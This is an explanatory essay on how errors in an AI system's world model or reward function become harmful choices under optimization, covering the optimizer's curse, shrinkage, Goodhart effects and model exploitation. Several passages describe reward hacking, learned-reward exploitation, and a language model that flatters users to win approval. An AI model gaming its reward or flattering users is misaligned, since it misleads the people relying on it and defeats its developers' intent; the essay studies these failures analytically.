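# How errors in an AI's world model become value failures under optimization

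## Wrong beliefs, wrong values and what optimization does to each

An AI system that chooses its own actions needs a prediction of what each action will lead to and a standard for ranking the results. A fault in either can make it do harm. A delivery robot may drive into a river because its map shows a bridge that collapsed last winter, or because its designers never penalized driving into rivers. The two failures look the same to an observer, but fixing the first requires a new map, while the second requires new goals. A thorough search tends to settle on plans that score well only because of a mistake, so the two faults become harder to tell apart as systems get better at searching for high-scoring plans.

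### The parts of a decision

The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) describes the field's central idea as specifying what an agent should want and leaving open how it should behave. The *reward function* is a rule that scores states and actions, and it represents what the system is meant to achieve. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state. The *return* is the total reward a policy collects over time, usually with later rewards discounted. A *world model* is the system's internal prediction of what follows from each action. An agent can learn without a world model, but with one it can try out plans before acting on them. Ding notes that the benefit depends on how accurate the model is.

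The standard formal setting is a Markov decision process, written (S, A, T, d₀, R, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. T gives the probability that action a in state s leads to each possible next state, d₀ gives the probabilities of the starting states, R(s, a) is the reward, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Following π produces a series of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, and the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The value of the policy, J(π), is its average return. The agent has only an estimate of T, which is its world model.

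*Value* can also be written in a way that keeps the two ingredients apart, as the theoretical paper *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) does:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

The sum runs over all pairs of state and action. F(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that policy π reaches state s and takes action a there. F depends on π and T but not on R, and R contains no information about which states follow from which actions. The paper calls a decision process without its reward function an *environment*, and one without its transition probabilities a *task*. Ranking two policies requires both, because the environment determines where each policy leads and the task determines how good those destinations are. An error in either can therefore produce a wrong ranking, and since J is a single number, its value doesn't indicate where the error was.

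### Two robots at a bridge

Suppose a robot has to reach the far side of a river. Crossing an old bridge is worth 10 if the bridge holds and −20 if it fails. A safe route is worth 1. The true chance that the bridge holds is 0.2, so crossing the bridge is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−20) = −14 on average, and the robot should take the safe route.

A misinformed robot has the right rewards, but its world model puts the chance of crossing the bridge safely at 0.9 instead of 0.2. It computes an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7 for crossing, so it crosses. A reckless robot has the right chance, 0.2, but its reward function scores a fall as 0 instead of −20. It computes an expected reward of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2 for crossing, which is still more than the 1 it would get by not crossing, so it crosses too. In the formula, the misinformed robot has F wrong and the reckless robot has R wrong.

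The misinformed robot has a *belief error*, which is a fault in what a system takes to be true when its goals are as intended. The reckless robot has a *value error*, which is a fault in what a system pursues or how it weighs outcomes when its beliefs are accurate. Both crossings are *value failures*, meaning behaviour that looks as if the system pursued the wrong goal, whatever the cause. An onlooker who knew the state of the bridge would conclude that neither robot cared whether it fell in.

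We can learn more through a *belief intervention*, in which we change what a system takes to be true, hold everything else fixed, and see whether its behaviour changes. Here, we would give both robots the accurate figure of 0.2.

| Robot | Chance that the bridge holds | Score for a fall | Expected from crossing | Expected after accurate news | Choice after the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformed | 0.9 | −20 | 7 | −14 | safe route |
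| Reckless | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | bridge |

Accurate news about the bridge makes only the misinformed robot change course. With the right rewards, crossing beats the safe route only when the bridge's chance of holding is above 0.7. If falls are scored at 0, that threshold drops to 0.1. A false report that the bridge was certain to collapse would turn both robots back, so their behavior wouldn't show which one was misinformed.

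*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) recommends much the same procedure for language models. It starts from the idea that knowing two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions helps to predict the third, and suggests putting a model into closely related scenarios that differ in what it has reason to believe. Its example is a dog that whines at the door and, once let out, plays in the garden. The dog may be exploiting its owner's belief that it needs the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, habit becomes the more likely explanation. With language models, both the beliefs and the desires are usually in doubt, and a prompt meant to supply a fact may prompt role-play instead, so the results are harder to interpret than in the bridge example.

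The diagnosis matters because the wrong repair can appear to work. Suppose the designers of the misinformed robot see it fall, assume that its penalty for falling is too low, and raise it. Once the penalty exceeds 80, the robot computes an expected value below 1 for the bridge (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 1) and takes the safe route. The falls stop, but the robot's estimate is still wrong, and now its rewards are wrong too. At another bridge, which does hold nine times in ten, it will refuse a crossing worth 7 on average.

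### Where others draw the line

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper, points out that writers on AI safety disagree about whether "misaligned" describes an agent's goals or its behaviour. Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) combines the two by defining misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. On this account, a system that tries to make money on the stock market but loses it because it was mistaken about a share price is incompetent but still aligned. Carlsmith adds that misaligned behaviour typically looks competent, more like a missile homing in on the wrong target than a power station melting down. This description is useful, but it doesn't distinguish the robots, because the misinformed robot also drives straight and efficiently to the wrong place.

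Carlsmith doubts that the distinction will always be deep or easy to draw. One reason, given in a footnote, is that if the trading system's false beliefs are held fixed, its owners would prefer it to be trying to lose money. So whether an objective is right depends partly on the beliefs that go with it, which is also why the penalty of 80 seemed to work.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* traces misalignment to faults in goals. Either developers gave the system an imperfect stand-in for the goal they had in mind, or the system drew the wrong general lesson from its training data. The report's explanation does not treat mistaken beliefs about the world separately. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, does so by distinguishing misalignment, where a system knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend, from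 mistakes, where the system does not know it is causing harm. In the paper's example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance.

Shah and colleagues sort risks this way because the remedies differ. They propose addressing misalignment with better oversight in training, plus monitoring and access controls in case the training fails. For mistakes, they suggest more capable systems, staged deployment, automatic checks on the safety of actions, and keeping AI out of extremely high-stakes situations. They say that their risk areas overlap. They use "knowingly" broadly enough to include a model that training has taught to "honestly believe" that some harmful action is good, which could equally be classed as a belief error.

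They then set mistakes aside, arguing that ordinary safety engineering such as testing works well where there is no adversary, and that severe harm is much less likely to come from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment. This may be right for the power line, where the agent ran into a gap in its knowledge by bad luck. It is less convincing for an agent that searches hard for the best plan, because the search can find plans that exploit the agent's errors, as an adversary would.

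### Why search finds errors

A robot might face a long row of bridges, all as bad as the one above. Each bridge independently has a 1 in 20 chance of being misjudged, in which case the world model's estimate is 0.9 instead of the correct 0.2. If the robot picks a bridge at random and crosses it, it meets an error 5% of the time. But if it compares all the bridges and the safe route and chooses the highest score, it crosses a misjudged bridge whenever there is one, because a misjudged bridge scores 7, which beats the safe route, while a correctly judged one scores −14. The chance that at least one bridge is misjudged is about 40% with ten bridges and over 99% with a hundred. The world model is equally accurate in both cases, but comparing more options takes the robot from usually choosing the safe route to almost never choosing it.

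Pessimistic errors do no damage here. If the model rated some of these bridges at 0.05, they would score even lower and the robot would avoid them. In general, even if a model's errors are pessimistic as often as they are optimistic, the search will pass over many of the pessimistic ones and select the optimistic ones.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) reports this in a planner that steers an agent through a door between two rooms. The world model predicts a compressed description of the agent's camera image after a sequence of actions. The planner draws 300 candidate sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted outcomes are closest to an image of the goal, draws new candidates resembling those, and repeats. The researchers executed the current plan after every round. On 148 problems, the success rate rose to 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28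 after 60. Over the normal budget of 30 rounds, the plan's predicted outcome kept getting closer to the goal image.

Some candidate plans have a low predicted cost because they are good, and others only because the model underestimates their cost. The share of the second kind grew as the search went on. At round 10, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their real costs. At round 20, only 44% did, and the rest was model error.

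Tian and colleagues also traced the error to the training data, where the stored positions moved half as far per action as the agent in the images did. The model learned both rates and underestimated how far an action moves the agent, and the failing plans relied on this error by using oversized actions. When the researchers retrained the model on corrected positions and left the planner's goal unchanged, success after 30 rounds rose from 0.39 to 0.82. Retraining on the faulty positions barely helped, so the improvement did not come from the extra training. This was a belief intervention on a working system, and it had the same result as the one on the misinformed robot.

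The faulty model had passed the usual check, a low average error on held-out data. The kind of testing Shah and colleagues rely on can still catch such a fault, but only if somebody runs the planner at full strength and executes the plans it finds. Not every search goes wrong. Of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, seven no longer solved between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at some earlier round, while for the other six the figure was 8% or less.

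*Model exploitation* is the usual name for a policy scoring well in a learned world model by relying on the model's errors. The term caught on after 2018 and now also has a formal definition. Search exploits faults in the reward function in the same way. If designers accidentally overrate a few outcomes, a wide enough search will find a way to reach them. This leads to *reward hacking*, where a policy scores well on the stated reward but poorly on the intended one.

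A belief error that search has picked out tends to leave the agent with a lower score than it expected, by its own scoring, while a pure value error does not. The misinformed robot expected 7 and gets −14 on average. The reckless robot expected 2 and gets 2, because it counts falls as nothing.

The misinformed robot would often learn from its failures. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) describe when it would not. Their agent can represent only a limited set of world models, none of them true. It adopts the one that best fits its experience and acts optimally on it, and those actions produce the experience it learns from next. The agent can get stuck in bad behaviour this way. Their main example is flattery. A language model that cannot distinguish a user's approval from being correct agrees with the user, wins approval, and treats that approval as evidence that its beliefs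 are right. They conclude that developers should work on what systems are able to believe as well as on rewards. One could also describe the same language model as wanting approval, in which case the fault lies in its values. The formal result holds under either description, and it limits what correcting beliefs can achieve, because accurate information helps only a system that can represent it.

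### What each kind of evidence can show

A theorem applies to every system that meets its assumptions. It can prove that some kind of error must be possible, but not how often that error occurs in practice. Its assumptions may also be narrow. The results in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, for example, concern finite sets of states and actions. In a controlled experiment, a researcher can change a belief without changing the goal, which is the most direct way to establish a cause. But the settings are artificial, and two simulated rooms and a door are much simpler than a city street.

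Accident reports, such as those on self-driving car crashes, deal with real harm and draw on data recorded by the vehicle. But nobody can run the crash again with one belief corrected, so the cause remains an inference. Investigators of incidents involving language models can sometimes replay an episode with altered information. They may also have the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts. Smith and colleagues caution that this text is not always faithful to the reasoning behind the behaviour, so it may not show what the model believed.

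## Theory: the optimizer's curse, or why the chosen option disappoints

The robot choosing among a hundred bridges went wrong because a few of its estimates were far too high. Smaller errors can also mislead a chooser, even when every estimate is right on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler proved this and named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), a paper on decision analysis. The *optimizer's curse* is that the option chosen for its high estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated.

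### The theorem

Suppose a company is comparing n investments with true values μ(1), …, μ(n). The true value of an investment is the expected value that analysts would calculate if they had unlimited time and money. With a limited budget they produce rougher estimates, V(1), …, V(n). These estimates are unbiased: if the analysts could repeat their study many times, the estimates for each investment would average out to its true value. The company picks the investment with the highest estimate, which we can call c for "chosen". The theorem is

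E[μ(c)] ≤ E[V(c)]

where E is the average over repetitions of the study. On average, the chosen investment is worth no more than its estimate, and usually it is worth less.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let b be the investment that is truly best. V(c) is at least as high as V(b), because the company chose c. μ(c) is at most μ(b), because b is the best. Therefore

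V(c) − μ(c) ≥ V(b) − μ(b)

The right-hand side averages zero because the true values alone determine which investment is b, and each investment's estimate is unbiased. So the left-hand side, the company's disappointment, averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever some other investment has a chance of getting a higher estimate than b. The proof doesn't require the errors to be independent, equally large or normally distributed.

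Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, all with a true value of exactly 0. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is as likely to be negative as positive, but all three are negative only one time in eight, so the highest is usually positive, and it averages 0.85. A decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimate therefore expects 0.85 on average and gets 0.

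### What makes the gap larger or smaller

More options increase the disappointment. In the same example, it is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four, 1.54 with ten and 2.51 with a hundred. The growth slows, so going from ten options to a hundred adds slightly less than going from one to four.

The optimizer's curse can arise with a single option if the alternative is to do nothing. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, consider a change whose true effect is −1 and whose estimate has a standard error of 1. A decision-maker adopts the change if the estimate is above 0. The estimate is unbiased, but when she adopts the change, it is too high by about 1.53 on average. A robot faces the same problem when it chooses between a bridge whose value is uncertain and a safe route whose value is known.

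Errors that all the options share do less harm. If a company is comparing ways to develop one oil field, an overestimate of the oil in the ground raises all the estimates and favours none of the options. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the average disappointment is half the fixed amount. If both estimates are always wrong in the same direction, the chosen one is too high half the time and too low half the time, so the average disappointment is zero. If they are always wrong in opposite directions, the chosen estimate is always the high one.

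Real differences between the options also help, because they make it harder for a lucky estimate to overtake the best option. The 2006 paper gave figures for three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, but a fault in the simulation made the disappointment look too small. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction:

| Separation Δ | Chance of choosing the best option | Disappointment as first published | Corrected disappointment |
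|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The correction matters because even clear differences between options do not eliminate the disappointment. When the options are one standard error apart, the decision-maker picks the best one almost three times in four, but the chosen option still falls short of its estimate by more than half a standard error on average.

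The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate of what a choice will bring, and that the choice itself may still be the best one available. In the example with three worthless options, no other choice would have done better. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, likewise separates finding the best treatment from estimating how much the selected treatment achieves, and shows that the best correction depends on which of these the decision-maker wants. But inflated estimates lead to bad choices when they make an option look better than a safe alternative that is actually superior, or when some estimates are much noisier than others.

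### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with what one would have expected beforehand. Suppose that, before any analysis, true values follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ. This is the *prior*. The analysis then gives an estimate V with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of a true value μ, given the estimate, is proportional to

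exp(−(μ − m)²/2τ² − (V − μ)²/2σ²)

The first term penalizes values of μ far from the prior mean, and the second penalizes values far from the estimate. Completing the square gives another normal distribution, whose mean is

m + k(V − m), where k = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The adjusted estimate therefore lies between the prior mean and the original estimate. The *shrinkage* factor k is the fraction of the variation in estimates that comes from real differences between options. When the analysis is precise, k is close to 1 and the estimate barely moves, but as noise increases, k approaches 0 and the estimate moves almost all the way to the prior mean.

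Choosing the highest adjusted estimate removes the curse if the prior and the noise levels are right. An option's adjusted estimate is its average true value across all cases that would have produced the same set of estimates. The decision-maker makes the same choice in all those cases, so selection adds no bias.

When every option has the same prior and the same noise, shrinkage lowers the high estimates but doesn't change the ranking. Unequal noise can reverse the ranking. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Option A has an estimate of 2 and a noise standard deviation of 1, so k = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 and the adjusted estimate is 1. Option B has an estimate of 4 and a noise standard deviation of 3, so k = 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1 and the adjusted estimate is 0.4. B looked twice as good as A, but A is the better choice. B would have needed an original estimate above 10 to beat A. Someone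 who ranks options by their unadjusted estimates will tend to favour the ones that are least well understood. titotal warns people choosing between charities about this danger in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026).

### Where the prior comes from

Luke Muehlhauser, in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, calls this solution "rather straightforward". Christian Smith, a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, disagrees in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (Coverage Critic, 2019). He accepts that shrinkage may work well for an organization with many past estimates and accurate measurements of the outcomes. But most charitable programmes have no such record, and some causes that donors care about are entirely new. He calls the solution a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a simple procedure that requires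 something nobody has, in this case the prior.

Coverage Critic's essay also rejects two ways of making up for the missing data. The first is to treat all possibilities as equally likely, which is sensible when a friend is waiting in a café one block away and you don't know in which direction, but dangerous when you are guessing how the body responds to three times the tested dose of a vitamin. The second is to use intuition as a prior, as GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky has suggested. The essay argues that intuitions deserve weight but needn't take the form of a probability distribution, and that calling the result Bayesian gives it more authority than it deserves. It recommends looking for options that seem good under several different models, and funding projects whose results will soon show whether the models work.

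These are good suggestions, but they don't avoid the curse. If we choose the option that looks good under the most models, we will tend to choose one that some of the models overrate. Refusing to choose a prior doesn't avoid the curse either, because ranking options by their unadjusted estimates gives the same result as using a prior so wide that k is 1 for every option. Such a prior treats enormous values as being as plausible as ordinary ones, which people rarely believe.

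A rough prior can also be enough. In the example above, with the prior mean kept at 0, option A beats option B for any prior standard deviation below about 2.6. The decision-maker only has to know that true values as large as 4 are unusual. If she doesn't know even that, she can't use the calculation to choose between the options, and the objection stands.

Sometimes a system can estimate the amount of shrinkage from its own records. Hu and Tang tested this on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a Qwen model proposed four new versions, and the procedure kept the best if it beat the current version on a small set of test questions. They also scored every proposal on 600 other questions. When the small set had 16 questions, the winning version's real advantage over the average proposal in its round was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage, depending on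 the setting. They then estimated k from how much the scores varied within each round. In one run, shrinking the winners' advantages by this factor brought their average within 0.6 percentage points of the result on the 600 questions, compared with a gap of 5 points without shrinkage.

The correction was less useful for making decisions. Over whole runs, an acceptance rule based on shrinkage did no better than keeping the highest-scoring option. One reason may be that the procedure reused the same 16 questions in every round, whereas the theory assumes fresh ones. An agent that makes many similar decisions and sees the outcomes can learn how much to trust its estimates, but Coverage Critic's objection still applies to unfamiliar kinds of decisions.

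The theorem and its remedy, shrinkage, apply to the total estimate, whether its errors come from the world model or the reward function. Shrinkage can therefore reduce the damage before anyone knows where the errors come from. But calibrating it requires comparing estimates with results. An agent with a belief error can do this itself, but if the error is in its values, people who know what they intended have to make the comparison.

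### When the errors have heavy tails

The shrinkage formula assumes normally distributed errors, for which k is constant, so a higher estimate always means a higher expected value. This can fail if very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution.

Suppose an option is worth either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and its estimate is 10. If it is worth 1, the error was 9, and if it is worth 0, the error was 10. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, an error of 9 is over 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the option is almost certainly worth 1. But suppose instead that the probability density of a large error x falls only as 1/x³. Then an error of 9 is just 1.37 times as likely as an error of 10, and the estimate reveals little about the option's value. An estimate of 100 reveals even less:

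| Distribution of errors | Chance that the option is worth 1, if the estimate is 10 | Same, if the estimate is 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Falling exponentially (as e^−x) | 73% | 73% |
| Falling as 1/x³ | 58% | 51% |

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this pattern in *Whether or Where?*, assuming that true values have an upper limit and errors are independent of them. As selection becomes more extreme, the expected true value of the chosen option approaches that limit if errors are normally distributed. If the probability of an error falls exponentially with its size, the expected true value levels off above the average. If the errors have heavier tails than that, it falls back to the average for an option picked at random.

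A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, and *light-tailed* otherwise. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied how each kind affects strong optimization. Their title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is now the true value and X is the error, and ask how the average V among options scoring above a threshold t changes as t rises without limit.

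Under heavy-tailed error, the average of V returns to its ordinary, unselected level. Selection then achieves nothing, however high the scores. The theorem has four conditions:

- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is *subexponential*, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. For a very high level, the chance that two independent errors add up to more than it approaches twice the chance that one error alone exceeds it. In other words, a huge total almost always comes from one huge error.
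- The tail of V is sufficiently lighter than that of X. For some p > 1, tᵖ × P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero.

For light-tailed error, a companion theorem shows the opposite result, that the average of V rises without limit. The theorem again requires V and X to be independent. V must also have a finite mean and no upper limit, and P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) must go to zero as t grows. Each further unit of error then becomes so improbable that a very high score has to come partly from real value.

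Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in language models that developers train on a learned reward. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour, as measured by KL divergence, hoping to keep the system where the reward is accurate. The paper shows that if rewards under the original model are heavy-tailed, some policy earns an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence. This policy behaves almost exactly like the original but, with a probability of about c/t, produces outputs with rewards above t. This raises the average reward by about c, while the divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows. If true value is light-tailed, the policy's average true value ends up no higher than the original model's. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but they don't think training would necessarily find one.

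The method of optimization also matters. Instead of training a model further, developers often use best-of-n selection, which means drawing n responses from the model and keeping the one with the highest score. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that this avoids the severe form of the problem for a broad class of reward distributions, including some heavy-tailed ones, because the score can rise no faster than a power of log n.

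Kwa and colleagues tested which case applied in practice by sampling tens of thousands of texts and scoring them with two open reward models. Most of the distributions looked close to normal, and a search for texts with extreme rewards found only modest rewards. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed. Yet earlier experiments had found that optimizing such rewards too hard lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because the errors depend on true value, which violates the independence condition.

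In one example, true values follow a standard normal distribution. Scores are noisy for options with a true value between −1 and 1, and exact for all others. Every error is normal or zero, and errors average zero at every level of true value. The very highest scores then come almost entirely from the mediocre options, and the average true value of the selected options goes to 0.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) calculates when this kind of reversal sets in. Suppose correct answers to a question get higher scores on average than wrong ones, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. A larger sample helps at first, until the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one. With normal scores this happens at around

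n = exp(d²/2s²)

where d is the difference between the average scores and s is the difference between the standard deviations. If d = 1 and s = 0.5, the reversal comes at about 7 answers. If s = 0.25, it comes at about 3,000. A developer who tested only small samples would see steady improvement in the second case.

Choosing the option with the highest measured value can even do worse than choosing at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, where optimizing the measure too hard is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs a case of the strong form in which large errors tend to occur where true value is low. As the measure rises, true value falls towards its minimum, and falls faster when the error has a lighter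 tail. The thickness of the tail is therefore a reliable guide to the effect of optimization only if the errors are independent of true value.

Gui and colleagues found few reversals on real data. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses to each question, the only failures were in code generation. But a sample of n responses mostly tests the top 1/n of the score distribution, so 32 responses provide little evidence about the top thousandth. In their simulations, some heavy-tailed errors still produced no decline at 512 options, although the theorem guarantees an eventual decline.

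### The same bias in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can build the curse into the estimates themselves. In Q-learning, one of the field's standard methods, an agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return it will get if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. When it takes the action, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it moves Q(s, a) some way towards the target

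r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The Q-values are noisy, especially early in training, so their maximum tends to be too high. This is *maximization bias*. The inflated target raises the estimate for s, which in turn enters the targets for the states before it, and the optimism spreads backwards.

Suppose an agent can stop, for a reward of 0, or go on to a state with ten actions, each truly worth −0.5. If its estimates of those actions have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average −0.5 + 1.54 = 1.04. Ignoring discounting, going on will look better than stopping by about 1 on average, when it is really worse by 0.5. An agent that keeps learning from its own actions will try the overrated ones and gradually correct its estimates, but an agent that learns only from a fixed set of past data can't do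 this.

Hado van Hasselt proposed *double Q-learning* in 2010 to address this. The agent keeps two sets of estimates, Q₁ and Q₂, and updates a randomly chosen one after each step, so that they learn from different experiences. To update Q₁, it picks the action with the highest Q₁ value in s′ but uses Q₂'s estimate of that action in the target. To update Q₂, it does the reverse. If Q₁ overestimates an action by luck, Q₂ is no more likely to overestimate that action than any other. In the example, the chosen action gets an average estimate of −0.5, and the agent stops.

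Double Q-learning gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen action, but that action may not be the best one, so the method tends to underestimate the best available value, which is often safer than overestimating it. Pessimistic methods for learned world models go further and deliberately lower estimates where the model is uncertain.

Hu and Tang recommend the same separation for systems that rewrite their own instructions. Scoring the first and current versions on 64 questions not used in selection removes the average bias from the reported improvement, although a single estimate is still typically off by about 6 percentage points.

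### Errors that are not noise

Separating choice from evaluation works only if the second set of estimates has different errors from the first. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how it can fail even with unlimited, noise-free data. Suppose the benefit of a treatment rises steadily with the dose, reaches 1 at a dose of 0.99, and then drops to 0 at the maximum dose of 1. An analyst fits a straight line through the origin to data spread evenly over all doses. The line fits extremely well, with an average squared error of about 0.003, but it keeps rising up to the maximum dose. The analyst therefore recommends that dose and predicts a benefit of 0.995, when the actual benefit is 0.

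A second analyst who fits a line to fresh data will get the same line, with the same error in the same place. Shrinkage based on the model's average error would barely lower the prediction, because that average is tiny. More flexible models don't necessarily solve the problem. To keep them from fitting noise, designers usually pull their estimates towards zero where data are scarce, which makes an option look too good if its true value is negative. Bastani and colleagues also simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities, and designed the simulation so that no assignment could beat a random one. A standard evaluation method still reported employment gains of around 60%.

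The theory of the optimizer's curse poorly describes a planner whose world model is systematically wrong. The theory treats errors as random noise attached to a list of options, so the disappointment depends on how noisy the estimates are and how many options there are. In the dosing example, the analyst doesn't need to compare many options to find the error, because the line's upward slope leads straight to it. Similarly, successive rounds of search led Tian and colleagues' planner towards the oversized actions that its world model misjudged. With errors of this kind, the disappointment can be as large as the worst error the planner can reach, even if the model is accurate almost everywhere else.

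## Theory: when an imperfect world model ranks plans wrongly

A plan can turn out worse than the world model predicted and still be the best plan available, so a faulty model leads an agent to a worse choice only if it ranks plans in the wrong order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (May 2026) uses this observation to define model exploitation and works out when an inaccurate model must rank some plans wrongly.

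### Rankings and the size of errors

Take two transition models, T and T′, which give different probabilities for what follows from each action. One could be the real environment and the other an agent's world model. The rewards are the same in both. Write J_T(π) for the value of policy π when transitions follow T. The two models are *exploitable* if there are policies π and π′ for which

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

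In words, π is better than π′ under one model and worse under the other. The paper calls this reversal a *value inversion*. The misinformed robot is an example, since its world model ranks the bridge above the safe route, although the safe route is really better.

The size of a model's error doesn't determine whether it inverts a ranking. With the robot's rewards, crossing beats the safe route whenever the bridge's chance of holding is above 0.7. If the true chance is 0.2 and the model's estimate is 0.6, the model overrates the crossing by 12 points but still ranks it below the safe route. If the true chance is 0.69 and the estimate is 0.71, the model overrates the crossing by only 0.6 points but wrongly ranks it above the safe route. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) gives the general reason. A comparison of two policies depends on the difference between the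 model's errors on them, so a model that underestimates every policy by the same amount ranks them all correctly.

Older theory is about the size of errors. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) designed an agent that explores an unknown environment and plans with a model of the states it has visited often. Their *simulation lemma* shows that the agent can rely on this model if its transition probabilities and rewards are close enough to the true ones, because every policy's return in the model is then close to its true return.

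Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the usual modern version and then improve it. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model has them right. Let δ be the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, for whichever state and action it predicts worst. The usual version says that, for every policy,

|J_T(π) − J_T′(π)| ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)²

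With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 99. That is almost no help, because no policy can earn more than 100. The usual proof in effect lets the model misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than there is. Lobel and Parr instead track the share of probability on which the two models still agree, which is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after t steps. They obtain

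|J_T(π) − J_T′(π)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ))

which is 49.7 in the same example. They also construct a case in which the error is exactly this large, so nobody can improve the bound without further assumptions.

If this bound is B, an agent that finds the best policy in the wrong model loses at most 2B compared with the truly best policy, because the model may overrate the chosen policy by up to B and underrate the best one by up to B. For the same reason, the model can rank two policies in the wrong order only if their true values differ by less than 2B. The lemma doesn't show whether any such error occurs.

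### Why almost every imperfect model misranks something

The main theorem of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* is that an imperfect world model will nearly always rank some plans wrongly. A model is *trivial* if every policy has the same value under it, and two models are *equivalent* if they rank all policies identically. If the set of policies is large enough, any two models that are neither trivial nor equivalent are exploitable. The set is large enough if it contains some policy along with every policy that differs from it by small changes in action probabilities.

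An example with two rivers shows why. Suppose a robot has to make one trip over each, with the same rewards as before, and a fall on one trip doesn't affect the other. Bridge A holds with probability 0.9 and bridge B with probability 0.8. The robot's world model is right about B but gives A a probability of 0.8 too. A policy consists of two numbers, the probability of crossing A and the probability of crossing B. Always crossing A instead of never crossing it adds 6 to the robot's true expected reward, and for B the gain is 3. In the world model, the gain is 3 for each bridge.

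The pairs (6, 3) and (3, 3) are the *gradients* of the two value functions, and each points in the direction in which value rises fastest. They point in different directions, so some change of policy must help under one model and hurt under the other. Crossing A slightly more often and B slightly less often is such a change if the amounts are right:

| Policy | True value | Value in the world model |
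|---|---|---|
| Always crosses both bridges | 11 | 8 |
| Always crosses A, crosses B 97% of the time | 10.91 | 7.91 |
| Crosses A 98% of the time, always crosses B | 10.88 | 7.94 |

The world model ranks the last two policies the wrong way round.

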